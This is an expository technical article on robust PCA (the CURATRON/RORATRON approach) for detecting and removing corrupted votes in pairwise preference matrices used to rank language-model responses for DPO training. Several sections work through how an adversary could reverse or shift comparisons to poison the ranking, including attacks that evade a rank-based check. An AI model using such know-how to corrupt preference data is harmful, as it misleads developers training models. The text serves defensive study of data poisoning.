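# Robust PCA for removing corrupted comparisons from a preference matrix before ranking responses

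## Ranking responses from comparisons that may be corrupted

Robust principal component analysis (robust PCA) splits a table of numbers into a part with a simple, regular structure and a part that is zero except for a few errors of unknown size and location. One proposed use is in training language models, where developers collect votes on pairs of responses to the same prompt, rank the responses from the votes, and train the model towards the top-ranked ones. If someone has reversed some of the votes, the ranking can be wrong. Under common models of choice, votes that nobody has altered give a table with a very simple structure after a logarithmic change of scale. Reversed votes disturb that structure, and robust PCA can sometimes find and remove them. *CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) develops this idea for language-model data by combining a ranking model from Rajkumar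 and Agarwal (2016) with a robust PCA algorithm from Netrapalli and colleagues (2014).

### From comparisons to training pairs

Training a model to give good answers requires a measure of answer quality, but nobody can write a formula for qualities such as helpfulness or tone, so developers use human judgments instead. The main intuition for why this works, according to Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that both people and AI models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Annotators can rate each response on a scale or say which of several they prefer, and Lambert says the common practice is to train on those preferences.

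Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular training method that takes pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". It raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, while a penalty keeps the model close to its initial version.

When there are more than two responses, the developer has to turn a ranking into pairs. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses to each prompt and having another model score them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest the rejected one, and for most prompts the pair was kept only if the scores differed by at least two points on a ten-point scale. A ranking computed from pairwise votes can be used in the same way. Other recipes differ mainly in how they select the rejected response. Lambert describes datasets that pair the best response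 with a random lower-scoring one, whereas *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) recommends a rejected response about two standard deviations below the prompt's average reward. The chosen response seems to matter more, since *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that DPO's results depend mainly on its quality. A corrupted vote that puts the wrong response first is therefore likely to do more harm than one that swaps two responses in the middle.

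### The preference matrix and the Bradley–Terry–Luce model

The preference matrix P for n responses to one prompt is n × n, and its entry P_ij is the probability that an annotator prefers response i to response j. The annotator must choose one of the two, so P_ij + P_ji = 1. The diagonal entries are 1/2 by convention.

The developer can't observe P directly, so they collect K independent votes for each pair and estimate P_ij as the share that response i won. In practice K is often small. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons, and notes that few public collections keep separate labels from several annotators.

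The usual model of such votes is the Bradley–Terry–Luce (BTL) model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. It gives every response i a score s_i, and the probability that i beats j is

P_ij = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j)).

The odds that i beats j are P_ij / (1 − P_ij), and in this model their logarithm, the log-odds, is s_i − s_j. Equal scores give log-odds of 0, so i beats j with probability one half. A lead of 1 raises that probability to 0.73, and a lead of 4 raises it to 0.98. Because only differences between scores matter, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Higher scores are better here, but Nguyen and colleagues write the model with the opposite sign, so lower parameters are better in their version.

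### Random disagreement and deliberate reversal

Annotators can disagree even when no votes are corrupted. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a detailed answer may please one user and seem too verbose to another. The BTL model represents this disagreement with a probability P_ij strictly between 0 and 1. Such disagreement misleads only when there are few votes. If response i wins 73% of votes in the long run, a majority of five votes will still favour the other response about one time in eight. With a hundred votes, the observed share will usually be within four or five percentage points of the true one. Sampling noise is the difference between the observed and true log-odds that results from having finitely many votes.

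Careless voting does limited damage to a ranking if the mistakes are random. If annotators reverse one vote in five at random, a response that should win 98% of its votes against another wins about 79%, which is still a clear majority.

An adversary who reverses every vote on a chosen pair of responses turns a 98% win rate into 2%. Collecting more votes through the same compromised channel only makes the false result look more certain. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) distinguishes forging new votes from altering votes that real people have cast. Altering a vote moves a win from one response to the other, so the paper's guarantee must count it as roughly twice as much corruption as forging one.

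There is good evidence that real preference data is noisy. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 online annotators judged pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. They agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The dataset's creators had reported 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two feedback datasets and found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that the inconsistency was biased in particular directions. More votes would not average out such errors, and they may affect too many comparisons for a method designed to remove a few large errors.

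Most evidence about manipulation comes from leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models and the site ranks the models with a version of the BTL model. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that an attacker could identify which model wrote a reply with more than 95% accuracy, and could then alter the ranking with roughly a thousand votes. Khosravi and Huo replayed 1.8 million recorded votes and found that adding a few hundred rigged ones led standard confidence intervals to support false orderings. Both studies are simulations, so they estimate how easy an attack would be but not how often attacks have happened. Rankings can also be fragile without an attacker. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*,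 searched for the most influential votes on Chatbot Arena and found that deleting 0.003% of all votes changed which model came first. A ranking of responses to a single prompt rests on far fewer votes than a public leaderboard, so an attacker would presumably need fewer still.

### One reversed comparison among five responses

For example, responses 1 to 5 have scores 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and there are enough votes to make sampling noise negligible. An adversary reverses the comparison between response 1, the best, and response 5, the worst. Response 1 should win with probability 0.98 but now appears to win with probability 0.02, which moves the log-odds from 4 to −4.

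Corrupted comparisons affect two simple ranking methods differently. Copeland ranking sorts the responses by how many others each one beats with probability above one half. The second method averages the log-odds in each response's row of the table, counting 0 for the comparison with itself. On uncorrupted data, this average recovers the scores exactly because the five scores sum to zero.

| Response | True score | Copeland wins, honest | Copeland wins, after reversal | Average log-odds, honest | Average log-odds, after reversal |
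|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | −2 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −0.4 |

Under Copeland ranking, the reversal produces a tie for first place and another for last. Ranking by row averages gives a worse result, with response 2 first and response 4 last. A developer who then paired the top and bottom responses for DPO would train the model to prefer response 2 over response 4 and would leave the best response out of the training data.

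The ranking error is the fraction of all pairs that a ranking orders against the true preference matrix. Five responses make ten pairs, and the ranking by row averages gets two of them wrong (1 against 2, and 4 against 5), so its error is 0.2. Copeland ranking has an error of 0, 0.1 or 0.2, depending on how the ties are broken. It limits the damage here because it counts each comparison as one win or loss, whatever the margin, whereas an average includes the full size of the false value. But an adversary who can reverse several of a response's comparisons can lower its Copeland rank too.

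### Rank, singular values and ordinary PCA

Repairing the table before ranking requires a regularity that the correct entries share and the corrupted ones break. For BTL data, that regularity is low rank. A matrix has rank one if all its rows are multiples of a single row, and the rank of any other matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. The singular value decomposition chooses these rank-one matrices to be orthogonal, meaning that their patterns do not overlap, and gives each a weight, called a singular value, that shows how much it contributes. The number of non-zero singular values equals the rank.

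The log-odds matrix, which contains the log-odds of every entry of P, has rank two under the BTL model because each entry is a difference of two scores. In the example, its five singular values are 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 and 0. After the single reversal they are 6.4, 6.4, 3.1, 3.1 and 0, so the rank rises to four. Nguyen and colleagues treat a log-odds matrix close to rank two as a sign of clean data and a higher rank as a sign of noise or corruption. Sampling noise alone raises the rank, usually by adding many small singular values.

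Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA), in the form relevant here, keeps the largest singular values and discards the rest. This gives the matrix of the chosen rank with the smallest sum of squared differences from the data. It works well when every entry has a small, independent error, since most of the error ends up in the discarded part. It fails on large errors because it squares them. The reversed comparison is off by 8, which counts as much as 64 separate errors of size 1, so the closest fit moves towards the false entry and fits the correct ones less well. In the example, the best rank-two fit gives response 1 log-odds of −3.7 against response 5, where the true value is 4 and the corrupted value is −4. It also shrinks the uncorrupted log-odds of response 2 against response 4 from 2 to 0.5.

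### The procedure in five steps

Robust PCA drops the assumption that every error is small. It splits the data into the sum of a low-rank matrix and a sparse matrix, and entries in the sparse matrix can be arbitrarily large. By contrast, *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) leaves the labels alone and changes the training loss to tolerate flipped ones. RORATRON, the procedure Nguyen and colleagues give for the case in which every pair of responses has votes, works as follows.

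1. Estimate the preference matrix. For each pair, take the share of the K votes that response i won as the estimate of P_ij, and set P_ji to one minus that share.
2. Transform every entry p into its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Honest BTL votes now give a matrix of rank two plus sampling noise.
3. Split this matrix by robust PCA into a low-rank part L, with the rank fixed in advance at two, and a sparse corruption part S. In the example, a correct split would put 4 in L and −8 in S for response 1 against response 5.
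4. Transform L back into probabilities by applying 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) to every entry x, and discard S.
5. Rank the responses by Copeland's method, counting for each one how many others it beats with a repaired probability above one half.

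## Why the log-odds of preferences form a rank-two matrix

RORATRON needs the rank of the low-rank part in advance and uses two for BTL data. This value follows from the BTL model in a few lines of algebra, which also show to what extent tampering can be detected from the rank of an observed matrix.

### The derivation

Under the BTL model, the log-odds that response i beats response j are s_i − s_j. Let s be the column of n scores and 1 a column of n ones, and let ᵀ turn a column into a row. The whole log-odds matrix is then

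L = s1ᵀ − 1sᵀ.

The first term has s_i in every position of row i, and the second has s_j in every position of column j. For the five responses with scores 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, L is:

| | vs 1 | vs 2 | vs 3 | vs 4 | vs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Response 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Response 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Response 4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Response 5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

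Each row is the row above it minus 1. In any BTL log-odds matrix, two rows differ only by a constant, so one complete row determines every other row up to an additive constant. The matrices s1ᵀ and 1sᵀ each have rank one, so their difference L has rank at most two. Its rank is exactly two unless all the scores are equal, in which case L is zero everywhere.

L is also skew-symmetric, meaning that L_ji = −L_ij. This is true of the log-odds of any preference matrix, whether or not it follows the BTL model, because P_ij + P_ji = 1. *Rank Aggregation via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (Gleich and Lim, 2011) uses two consequences of skew-symmetry: the rank is always even, and the non-zero singular values come in equal pairs. The next possible rank for a log-odds matrix after two is therefore four.

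Two multiplications give the size of the pair. Suppose the scores are centred to sum to zero, which doesn't change L. Let ‖s‖ be the length of s, the square root of the sum of the squared scores.

- L times 1 is ns. The column 1 has length √n and the result has length n‖s‖, so L stretches it by a factor of √n‖s‖.
- L times s is −‖s‖²1. The column s has length ‖s‖ and the result has length √n‖s‖², so the factor is again √n‖s‖.

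Since 1 and s are orthogonal, and the two results are also orthogonal, these factors are the two non-zero singular values. In the example, ‖s‖² = 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, and both singular values equal √50 ≈ 7.07. They grow with the number of responses and the spread of their scores, so the rank-two structure is strongest when there are many responses of clearly different quality.

### Why the logarithm is needed

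The preference matrix P itself generally does not have low rank. With w_i = exp(s_i), the BTL model becomes P_ij = w_i / (w_i + w_j), the form used in *Inductive Pairwise Ranking* (Niranjan and Rajkumar, 2017). Dividing each row i by w_i leaves a Cauchy matrix with entries 1 / (w_i + w_j). When all the scores differ, this matrix has a non-zero determinant, so P has full rank n.

*On The Structure of Parametric Tournaments* (Veerathu and Rajkumar) goes further and states that preference matrices always have high rank, citing a result on tournament matrices, where one side of each pair always wins. That claim is too strong for matrices of probabilities, because if all the responses are equally good, every entry of P is 1/2 and the rank is one.

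A full-rank matrix can also be very close to a low-rank one. Subtracting 1/2 from every entry of P in the example gives a skew-symmetric matrix with singular values of about 1.14, 1.14, 0.05, 0.05 and 0, so it is nearly rank two even without taking log-odds. The curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is almost straight near zero and flattens towards the ends, so the approximation gets worse as the scores spread out. If the better of two responses always won, the singular values would be about 1.54, 1.54, 0.36, 0.36 and 0. On the log-odds scale, the second pair is exactly zero for any finite scores.

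The logarithm also keeps corruption sparse, because it acts on each entry separately and a corrupted comparison still affects only its own two entries. Nguyen and colleagues rely on this when they extend their method to other models. But the logarithm changes the size of the corruption. Corruption can change a probability by at most 1, whereas reversing response 1 against response 5 changes the log-odds by 8, and reversing a more lopsided pair would change them more.

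### Other link functions and a wider class of preferences

The transformation log(p / (1 − p)), called the logit, is an example of a link function, which is a strictly increasing transformation from probabilities to the entire number line. Thurstone's 1927 model of choice needs a different link function because it sets P_ij = Φ(s_i − s_j), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Applying the inverse of Φ, called the probit, recovers the score differences, and the derivation above applies unchanged.

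Using the wrong one of these two links does little harm when the scores are moderate. The probabilities in the running example follow the BTL model, and applying the probit to them gives two singular values of 3.96 and two of about 0.02. Sampling noise would hide a discrepancy of that size in any realistic dataset.

In *When can we rank well from comparisons...?*, Rajkumar and Agarwal (2016) generalised both models to the class of preference matrices that have rank at most r under some link function. The BTL and Thurstone models belong to this class with r = 2, but even at rank two it contains many other matrices.

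Every skew-symmetric matrix of rank two has the form uvᵀ − vuᵀ for two column vectors u and v, so its entry for i against j is u_i v_j − v_i u_j. The BTL model is the special case in which u is the vector of ones and v is −s. A theorem of Rajkumar and Agarwal, which Nguyen and colleagues restate, shows that rank-two preferences are transitive exactly when u and v can be chosen so that u has only positive entries and v is orthogonal to u. Transitive here means that if i usually beats j and j usually beats k, then i usually beats k.

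The reason becomes clear if t_i stands for −v_i / u_i. The entry for i against j is then

u_i u_j (t_i − t_j).

When every u_i is positive, the response with the higher t is always the favourite, so sorting by t gives a ranking without contradictions. The u values control how decisive the comparisons are. Under the logit link, suppose response i leads response j by 1 on the t scale. Then i wins 73% of the time if both have u = 1, and 88% if one has u = 2 and the other has u = 1. The BTL model can't represent this difference because it fixes every u_i at 1. Together, u and v also determine the incoherence μ, which the recovery guarantees depend on.

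If every possible choice of u has entries of both signs, rank-two preferences can form a cycle. With u = (1, −0.5, −0.5) and v = (0, 0.87, −0.87), response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each with probability 0.70. So rank two alone doesn't guarantee a consistent order of the responses. Niranjan and Rajkumar also give a model that combines ordinary scores with a term for how particular items match up against each other. The log-odds matrix of this model has rank up to four.

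### Ranking from some of the pairs

Researchers first took an interest in low rank for ranking as a way to fill in missing comparisons. Gleich and Lim used Netflix film ratings, where each viewer had rated only a few films. They described five ways of turning ratings into a table of pairwise comparisons, including one based on log-odds, then fitted a rank-two matrix to the known entries and ranked the films by its row averages. To test the choice of rank, they also tried rank four on a table of average rating differences, and the relative error fell only from 0.284 to 0.251. The small improvement supports rank two as a reasonable summary of real comparisons, but the size of the remaining error shows that scores alone leave a fair amount unexplained.

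Without noise, n − 1 comparisons are enough if they connect all the responses. One can fix any response's score and find the others by adding one difference at a time. D'Aspremont, Cucuringu and Tyagi (2020) point out in *Ranking and synchronization from pairwise measurements via SVD* that errors accumulate along such chains, which is why practical methods fit all the comparisons together. Choosing pairs at random also requires more comparisons, on the order of n log n, because with fewer, some response would probably not appear in any of them.

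Rajkumar and Agarwal proved that this order of magnitude is enough for their wider class. Their algorithm, low-rank pairwise ranking, applies the link function to the observed vote shares and uses matrix completion to estimate the missing entries. It learns a good ranking from O(n log n) randomly chosen pairs, meaning at most some fixed multiple of n log n. Rajkumar (2018) adds in his thesis, *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, that each chosen pair needs O(log n) votes. The guarantee also requires transitive preferences, according to Agarwal's summary in *On Ranking and Choice Models*. Earlier guarantees for so few pairs covered only the BTL model and the noisy permutation model, where every comparison has the same probability of contradicting the true ranking.

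For 100 responses, n log n is about 460, compared with 4,950 pairs, but the fixed multiple matters. In simulations with 100 items, Gleich and Lim needed about 6n log n matrix entries, or roughly 2,760 out of 10,000, to recover the scores almost every time. If the factor of six also held for smaller problems, 6n log n would exceed the total number of entries until n reached about 17. A developer with five or six responses to a prompt would therefore probably save nothing by skipping pairs, and may as well compare them all. The theorem also assumes that all the votes are honest.

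### From missing entries to wrong ones

The closest precursor of the CURATRON idea comes from image and video classification. *Robust Late Fusion With Rank Minimization*, by Ye, Liu and colleagues, appeared a year after Gleich and Lim's paper and combines the outputs of classifiers whose confidence scores are on different scales. It converts each classifier's scores into a skew-symmetric matrix, with 1 where the classifier scored one image above another, −1 where it scored it below, and 0 for ties. It then looks for one rank-two matrix shared by all the classifiers, plus a sparse matrix of errors for each, by minimising the sum of the shared matrix's singular values plus a penalty on the absolute size of the errors. The paper reports a relative improvement of about 8% over the best earlier methods.

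Using only signs makes the tables independent of each classifier's scale, but it weakens the case for rank two. A table of signs has rank two only if the scores take two or three distinct values. With more values, the sparse part has to absorb some of the mismatch even when no classifier is wrong. Log-odds avoid this problem because they keep the margins. But Ye and colleagues could use the other classifiers' tables for the same items to help correct one classifier's error, whereas CURATRON must find errors from the internal structure of a single table.

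In *One-Bit Matrix Completion for Pairwise Comparison Matrices*, Massimino and Davenport (2013) treated each win or loss as a random event whose probability depends on an underlying matrix of score differences. They required that matrix, rather than the matrix of recorded wins and losses, to have low rank.

### Rank as a check for tampering

Reversing response 1 against response 5 adds a matrix S to L with only two non-zero entries, −8 in row 1, column 5 and 8 in row 5, column 1. S is skew-symmetric and has rank two, so L + S can have rank up to four, and in this example its rank is four. The reversal changes signs but not magnitudes, so the squares of the entries still add up to 100, as do the squares of the singular values. The second pair of singular values now contributes about 19 of that 100, where before the first pair contributed all of it.

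If an adversary corrupts several comparisons that all involve the same response, S still has rank two and the total rank is still at most four, so the rank doesn't measure how many comparisons were corrupted.

Sampling noise almost never fits a score difference exactly, so the log-odds matrix for five responses will nearly always have rank four, even if every vote is honest. The rank is then the same with or without tampering, and the only evidence of tampering is the size of the extra singular values. The table compares several cases for the running example. The values for honest votes are approximate and exclude samples in which one response wins every vote in a pair, because the log-odds would then be infinite.

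| Data | First pair of singular values | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Exact BTL log-odds | 7.07 | 0 |
| Response 1 against 5 reversed | 6.37 | 3.08 |
| Response 1 against 2 reversed | 7.04 | 0.70 |
| Honest, 100 votes per pair | about 7 | typically 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Honest, 1,000 votes per pair | about 7 | typically 0.2 |
| Response 1 made to lose to every other, consistently | 7.07 | 0 |

With a hundred votes per pair, reversing the best response against the worst stands out, but reversing response 1 against response 2 does not, because 0.70 is within the range that honest votes produce. The second attack is more useful to an adversary who wants to change the winner, since it puts response 2 alone in first place under Copeland ranking. Detecting it from the singular values would take roughly a thousand votes per pair, far more than preference datasets usually have.

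Nguyen and colleagues use closeness to rank two as a sign of clean data, but the last row of the table is a counterexample. There the adversary sets response 1's log-odds against responses 2 to 5 to −4, −3, −2 and −1, as if its score were −3. The five scores are again equally spaced, so the singular values are the same as those of the honest matrix, even though the best response now comes last. This attack requires corrupting all four of response 1's comparisons. With only three responses, the check cannot detect any attack, because every 3 × 3 skew-symmetric matrix has rank at most two.

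Adding more responses doesn't necessarily make a single reversal easier to detect from the singular values. In an otherwise exact BTL matrix, changing the log-odds of one pair by 8 can never raise the third singular value above 8, however many responses there are. But the largest singular value of the noise grows with the square root of n, the number of responses. If each entry has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, that value is about 20 for 400 responses, which is enough to hide the reversal. The corrupted entry is still wrong by 16 standard deviations, so the error would be obvious to anyone with a good estimate of the true value.

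## Which corruptions can be told apart from true preferences

Identifying a corrupted comparison requires a good estimate of the true scores, which is impossible if a different set of scores fits the data equally well. An adversary can try to create such a set by choosing false values that agree with one another. To succeed under the BTL model, the adversary must corrupt at least n/4 comparisons for at least one response. Robust PCA makes the weaker assumption that the honest log-odds have rank two, so whether corruptions can be identified also depends on how the scores are distributed.

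### What corruption looks like in log-odds

Nguyen and colleagues model the adversary as adding a sparse skew-symmetric matrix to the preference matrix. They assume that no response has more than d corrupted comparisons. The adversary can choose any pairs within that limit, and can make changes of any sign and size as long as the results are still probabilities. On the log-odds scale, the corruption of a pair is

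S_ij = (log-odds after corruption) − (true log-odds).

This is zero for every pair that the adversary left alone, so each response still has at most d corrupted comparisons.

The slope of the logit at probability p is 1 / (p(1 − p)), which is at least 4, so changing a probability by 0.1 changes its log-odds by at least 0.4. Nguyen and colleagues use the link function's Lipschitz constant to give a lower bound of this kind, but a Lipschitz constant limits how steep a function can be, so it gives only an upper bound on the change.

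Reversing every vote on a pair replaces p with 1 − p and changes the sign of the log-odds. The true value s_i − s_j becomes −(s_i − s_j), and the corruption is

S_ij = −2(s_i − s_j).

A reversal is therefore large between responses of very different quality and small between responses of similar quality. The table compares reversals with errors in which every vote in the dataset has a 10% chance of being flipped.

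| True lead of i over j | Honest win rate | Change in log-odds if an adversary reverses the pair | Log-odds after random flips | Change from random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | −0.2 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.73 | −2 | 0.78 | −0.22 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −4 | 1.42 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −6 | 1.83 | −1.17 |
| 4 | 0.98 | −8 | 2.05 | −1.95 |

With a hundred votes per pair, the estimated log-odds between two nearly equal responses have a standard error of about 0.2. Reversing a pair with a true lead of 0.1 moves the entry by one standard error, which is indistinguishable from sampling noise. The reversal also does little damage, because the two responses are almost equally good. Reversing a true lead of 4 moves the entry by 8, more than ten times the standard error of about 0.75 at that lead.

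Random flips change every entry except exact ties, so the corruption they cause is not sparse. If each vote flips with probability f, a win rate of p becomes (1 − f)p + f(1 − p). For any f below one half, this never changes the favourite in a pair, so Copeland ranking needs no correction. But the flips compress the scores. With f = 0.1, log-odds cannot exceed log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2, however good a response is.

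Robust PCA would correct very little of the compression. For the five responses in the running example, with scores 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, random flips at this rate give singular values of about 4.40, 4.40, 0.04, 0.04 and 0. The matrix is still almost exactly rank two, so nearly all the error would end up in the low-rank part L. The ranking would be correct, but a developer who kept only pairs with a large enough margin would discard too many pairs.

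### Two sets of scores for one table

The rank check cannot detect the earlier attack that made response 1 lose consistently to every other response, and neither can any other method that uses only the table. Adding a constant c to all of response i's log-odds gives exactly the table that honest votes would give if its score were s_i + c.

An adversary can make a response's true score impossible to determine by shifting only half of its comparisons. Suppose the adversary changes response 1's log-odds against responses 2 and 3 from 1 and 2 to −4 and −3, and leaves its comparisons with responses 4 and 5 alone. The unchanged comparisons imply a score of 2, which would make response 1 the best, while the changed ones imply a score of −3, which would make it the worst. The other responses' comparisons with each other can't show which score is correct, because they contain no information about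 response 1.

An adversary can create the same ambiguity with fewer corrupted comparisons per response by shifting a whole group of responses. The limit is d = n/4. Below it, only one set of scores fits (up to an added constant), provided that all pairs have been compared and the uncorrupted probabilities are exact.

1. Suppose that scores s and t both explain the observed table, each with at most d corrupted comparisons per response. Let δ_i = t_i − s_i.
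2. The two explanations predict different log-odds for a pair i, j exactly when δ_i ≠ δ_j. The observed value can match at most one prediction, so the pair counts as corrupted under s, under t or under both. Each response can therefore belong to at most 2d such pairs.
3. Put responses with the same δ into one group. If s and t differ by more than an added constant, there are at least two groups, and the smallest has at most n/2 members.
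4. The two explanations disagree about every comparison between a member of that group and a response outside it. Each member has at least n/2 of these, so 2d is at least n/2 and d is at least n/4, which contradicts the assumption.

An example with four responses shows that the limit can't be raised. Suppose their scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and an adversary reverses the comparisons of response 1 with 3 and response 2 with 4.

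| Comparison | Observed log-odds | Predicted by scores 3, 2, 1, 0 | Predicted by scores −1, −2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 against 3 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| 1 against 4 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 against 3 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 against 4 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 against 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both sets of scores match four of the six comparisons, and under either set, each response has exactly one corrupted comparison. The true scores rank the responses 1, 2, 3, 4, while the false ones rank them 3, 4, 1, 2. Collecting more votes would not help, because the table already contains exact values. The same construction works whenever the number of responses, n, is a multiple of four. The adversary splits the responses into two equal groups and shifts half of the comparisons between the groups by the same constant, so each response has n/4 shifted comparisons.

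In whole numbers, the limit allows one corrupted comparison per response for five to eight responses, two for nine to twelve, and 24 for a hundred. With 24 corrupted comparisons for each of a hundred responses, 1,200 of the 4,950 pairs could be false, and the true scores would still be the only ones that fit. But an adversary targeting a single response needs far fewer corrupted comparisons than one shifting the scores of half the responses. Corrupting 50 of that response's 99 comparisons is enough to give its false score a majority.

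When d is below n/4, a simple method also finds the scores. For a pair i, j, it adds the log-odds of i against k to the log-odds of k against j for each response k, counting 0 for a response against itself, and takes the median of the n sums. Every sum without a corrupted entry equals s_i − s_j. At most 2d of the sums can contain a corrupted entry, which is fewer than half, so the median also equals s_i − s_j.

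In the running example, the adversary changed response 1's log-odds against response 5 from 4 to −4. The sums through responses 2, 3 and 4 are 1 + 3, 2 + 2 and 3 + 1, and the direct comparison contributes −4 twice, once for k = 1 and once for k = 5. The median of 4, 4, 4, −4 and −4 is 4, the original log-odds. With finitely many votes, each sum combines the sampling noise of two comparisons, so the median is only an estimate.

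### When only some pairs have votes

The limit of n/4 assumes that every pair has votes. Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*, proved a condition for any set of compared pairs that connects all the items. With exact probabilities, the true scores are identifiable if and only if honest comparisons outnumber corrupted ones across every cut (a division of the items into two groups).

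Their proof also groups items by how far two rival explanations differ, and the n/4 limit follows directly from their condition. When all pairs have votes, each item in the smaller group is compared with at least n/2 items in the other group. Fewer than n/4 of these comparisons are corrupted, so most are uncorrupted.

The condition describes the worst case. If at least half of the comparisons across some cut are corrupted, the adversary can choose their values so that the true preferences are impossible to determine. If the values are chosen carelessly, they might be inconsistent with one another while the uncorrupted ones are consistent, and a developer might then identify the uncorrupted comparisons even though they are a minority.

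In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, five items have weights of 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21, where a weight is proportional to the exponential of a score. Only seven of the ten pairs have been compared, and three of those comparisons link items 1 and 2 to the rest. By corrupting just these three, the adversary makes the data perfectly consistent with weights of 14, 28, 8, 8 and 12, which moves item 1 from last place to second and item 2 to first. If all ten pairs had votes, the same attack would require six corrupted comparisons.

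Sparse comparisons are most vulnerable where only a few pairs connect two well-compared groups. Limiting the corruption per item gives little protection there, because an adversary can corrupt most of the connecting pairs while corrupting only a small share of any item's comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues found this weakness in two public datasets, GIF and YouTube, which contain cuts where a single corrupted comparison breaks the condition. For their experiments, they switched to datasets with complete rankings.

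Choosing pairs at random avoids such bottlenecks. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the limit is again one quarter if every pair has the same chance of being compared and that chance is at least a large enough multiple of (log n)/n. With high probability, the true scores are identifiable if the corrupted share of each item's comparisons stays below a quarter by some fixed margin, however small. An adversary who can exceed a quarter by such a margin can make the scores unidentifiable. The adversary here may also add and delete comparisons, and these changes count towards the limit.

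Below the limit, a proposed set of scores is easy to check. If the scores match more than three quarters of every item's comparisons, by the same fixed margin, they are the true ones. Wrong scores can match almost three quarters, so a simple majority isn't enough. Finding the right scores is harder when many pairs are missing, and Agarwal and colleagues' pruning algorithm has been proven to work only for much smaller shares of corruption.

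### Why rank two gives less protection

These limits depend on the BTL model, in which every uncorrupted entry is a difference of two scores. Robust PCA uses less information because it accepts any rank-two matrix as the low-rank part. Massimino and Davenport noted in *One-Bit Matrix Completion for Pairwise Comparison Matrices* that generic matrix completion, when used to fill in missing comparisons, similarly ignores the structure a comparison matrix has beyond its low rank.

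The loss can be severe. Suppose response 1 leads four others by 4 each, and those four are exactly tied. The honest log-odds matrix is zero except in the first row and the first column. An adversary now changes response 1's log-odds against response 5 to −4:

| | vs 1 | vs 2 | vs 3 | vs 4 | vs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Response 2 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response 3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
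| Response 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This matrix also has rank two, and so does any skew-symmetric matrix whose non-zero entries all lie in one row and the matching column. A method that checks only for low rank therefore has no basis for flagging corruption. The table is inconsistent with the BTL model, however, because response 5 can't beat response 1 while tying with three responses that lose to response 1. The median of the two-step sums gives the correct value of 4.

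*Non-convex Robust PCA* (Netrapalli, Niranjan and colleagues, 2014) gives the simplest example of the problem, a matrix with a single non-zero entry. Such a matrix is both sparse and low-rank, so the entry could belong to either part of the split. To exclude such cases, the paper requires the low-rank part to be incoherent, meaning that no small group of rows or columns dominates its pattern.

### Measuring incoherence

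Let U be the n × r matrix whose columns are the left singular vectors of L, one for each non-zero singular value and each of length one. Let V be the same for the right singular vectors. L is μ-incoherent if every row of U and every row of V has length at most

μ√(r/n).

The squared entries of U add up to r, so the average squared row length is r/n. The smallest valid μ² is therefore the largest squared row length divided by the average. It equals 1 when all rows have the same length and is at most n/r. The sufficient condition used by Netrapalli and colleagues, d ≤ n/(512μ²r), allows fewer corrupted comparisons as μ grows.

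For BTL data with centred scores, the earlier calculation of the singular values shows that the two columns of U can be the column of ones divided by √n and the score column s divided by its length ‖s‖. Because the two singular values are equal, other choices of U are possible, but they only rotate its rows and leave their lengths unchanged. The squared length of row i is

1/n + s_i²/‖s‖².

Dividing the largest of these by the average, 2/n, gives

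μ² = ½ (1 + max s_i² / mean s_i²).

μ depends only on the shape of the score distribution, so multiplying all the centred scores by ten leaves it unchanged. The sign of a centred score doesn't matter either, so a terrible response raises μ as much as an excellent one equally far from the mean.

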